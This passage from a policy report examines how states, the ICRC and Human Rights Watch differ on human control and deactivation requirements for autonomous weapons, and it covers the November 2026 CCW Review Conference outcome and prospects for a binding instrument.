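Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC treated them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with the details varying by case. Australia, Canada and Israel saw them as tools to use where circumstances required. The December draft had already used "should", and the chair's September wording left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. The compromise helped states agree, but a reviewer cannot tell from it whether a boat without a stop order fails the review.

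### Positions on a future treaty

The United States holds that IHL always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It considers intervention and neutralisation useful but sometimes infeasible. Under this approach, the patrol boat could comply without a stop order if its owner showed that other measures made its attacks lawful.

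Russia goes further in leaving the choice to governments. At the preparatory session for the Review Conference, it called human control important but said states should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations transcript. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Under this approach, each navy would decide whether its boats needed a stop function.

China's position is less clear. Its 2022 working paper listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: lethality, full autonomy, impossibility of termination (nobody can stop the weapon once it has started), indiscriminate effects, and the ability to evolve beyond human expectations. The paper's wording suggests that a ban would cover only weapons with all five. If so, a state could avoid the ban by adding a stop command, even an unreliable one, and a weapon that nobody could stop would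 fall outside the ban if it didn't learn.

In September 2026, China still wanted human control at the core of the text, but it objected to prescribed limits on an operation's duration and area and proposed the wording "as needed" for deactivation. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, argues that China commits to human control rhetorically while leaving ample room for interpretation. The September proposals fit that description fairly well.

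The ICRC (2026) wants a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons from targeting people directly and restricts them to objects that are military "by nature". A warship is military by nature, whereas a fishing boat carrying explosives becomes a military target only through its use. The ICRC told the GGE that this limit would make autonomous weapons much less likely to strike civilian objects.

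The ICRC's limit would bar the patrol boat from firing autonomously on any fishing boat, including one that attackers were using. An operator who had examined the craft could still order an attack if the law allowed it. Attackers would gain some advantage from using fishing boats, but the navy would no longer depend on software to identify which of two similar boats had explosives below deck. This trade-off is probably a good one in waters with real fishing crews.

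Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it urged states to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon and the rule that only humans may change its targets and mission parameters. It was willing to leave some stronger provisions for later negotiations, but wanted those negotiations to start at once.

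### The Review Conference and the votes behind it

By the end of the September session, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 parties. That would win a majority vote, but under the consensus rule a single objecting state can block a decision.

Before the conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The talks ran in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and ended with a weaker mandate. The GGE now has two years, until late 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group can recommend the instrument's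 legal form, including a binding protocol.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Americans were hesitant about a treaty but had looked for a compromise. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

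The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one. Both reactions are fair, because the GGE's task has changed from formulating elements to producing an instrument, but the states that resisted a treaty in November can block one in 2028.

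Support is much wider in the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by vote. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that set up two days of informal talks in New York, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, calling for states to negotiate an instrument. These votes put pressure on governments but don't require them to build stop orders into their weapons.

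States could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. They wouldn't need Russia's or America's agreement, so they could require both a human stop and an automatic one. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the countries building the most autonomous weapons might stay out. A CCW protocol that includes those countries could protect more people even with a weaker stop requirement, as long as it requires more than "as needed".

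For now, the patrol boat's owner must follow international humanitarian law in war, other applicable international law in peacetime, and its own national rules. The Group of Governmental Experts' measures on deactivation and mission parameters add no binding duties. The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took about two and a half years to enter into force. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons agreed in late 2028 might not apply until 2031, and then only to states that had accepted it. A boat launched in 2027 could patrol for four years before the protocol took effect.
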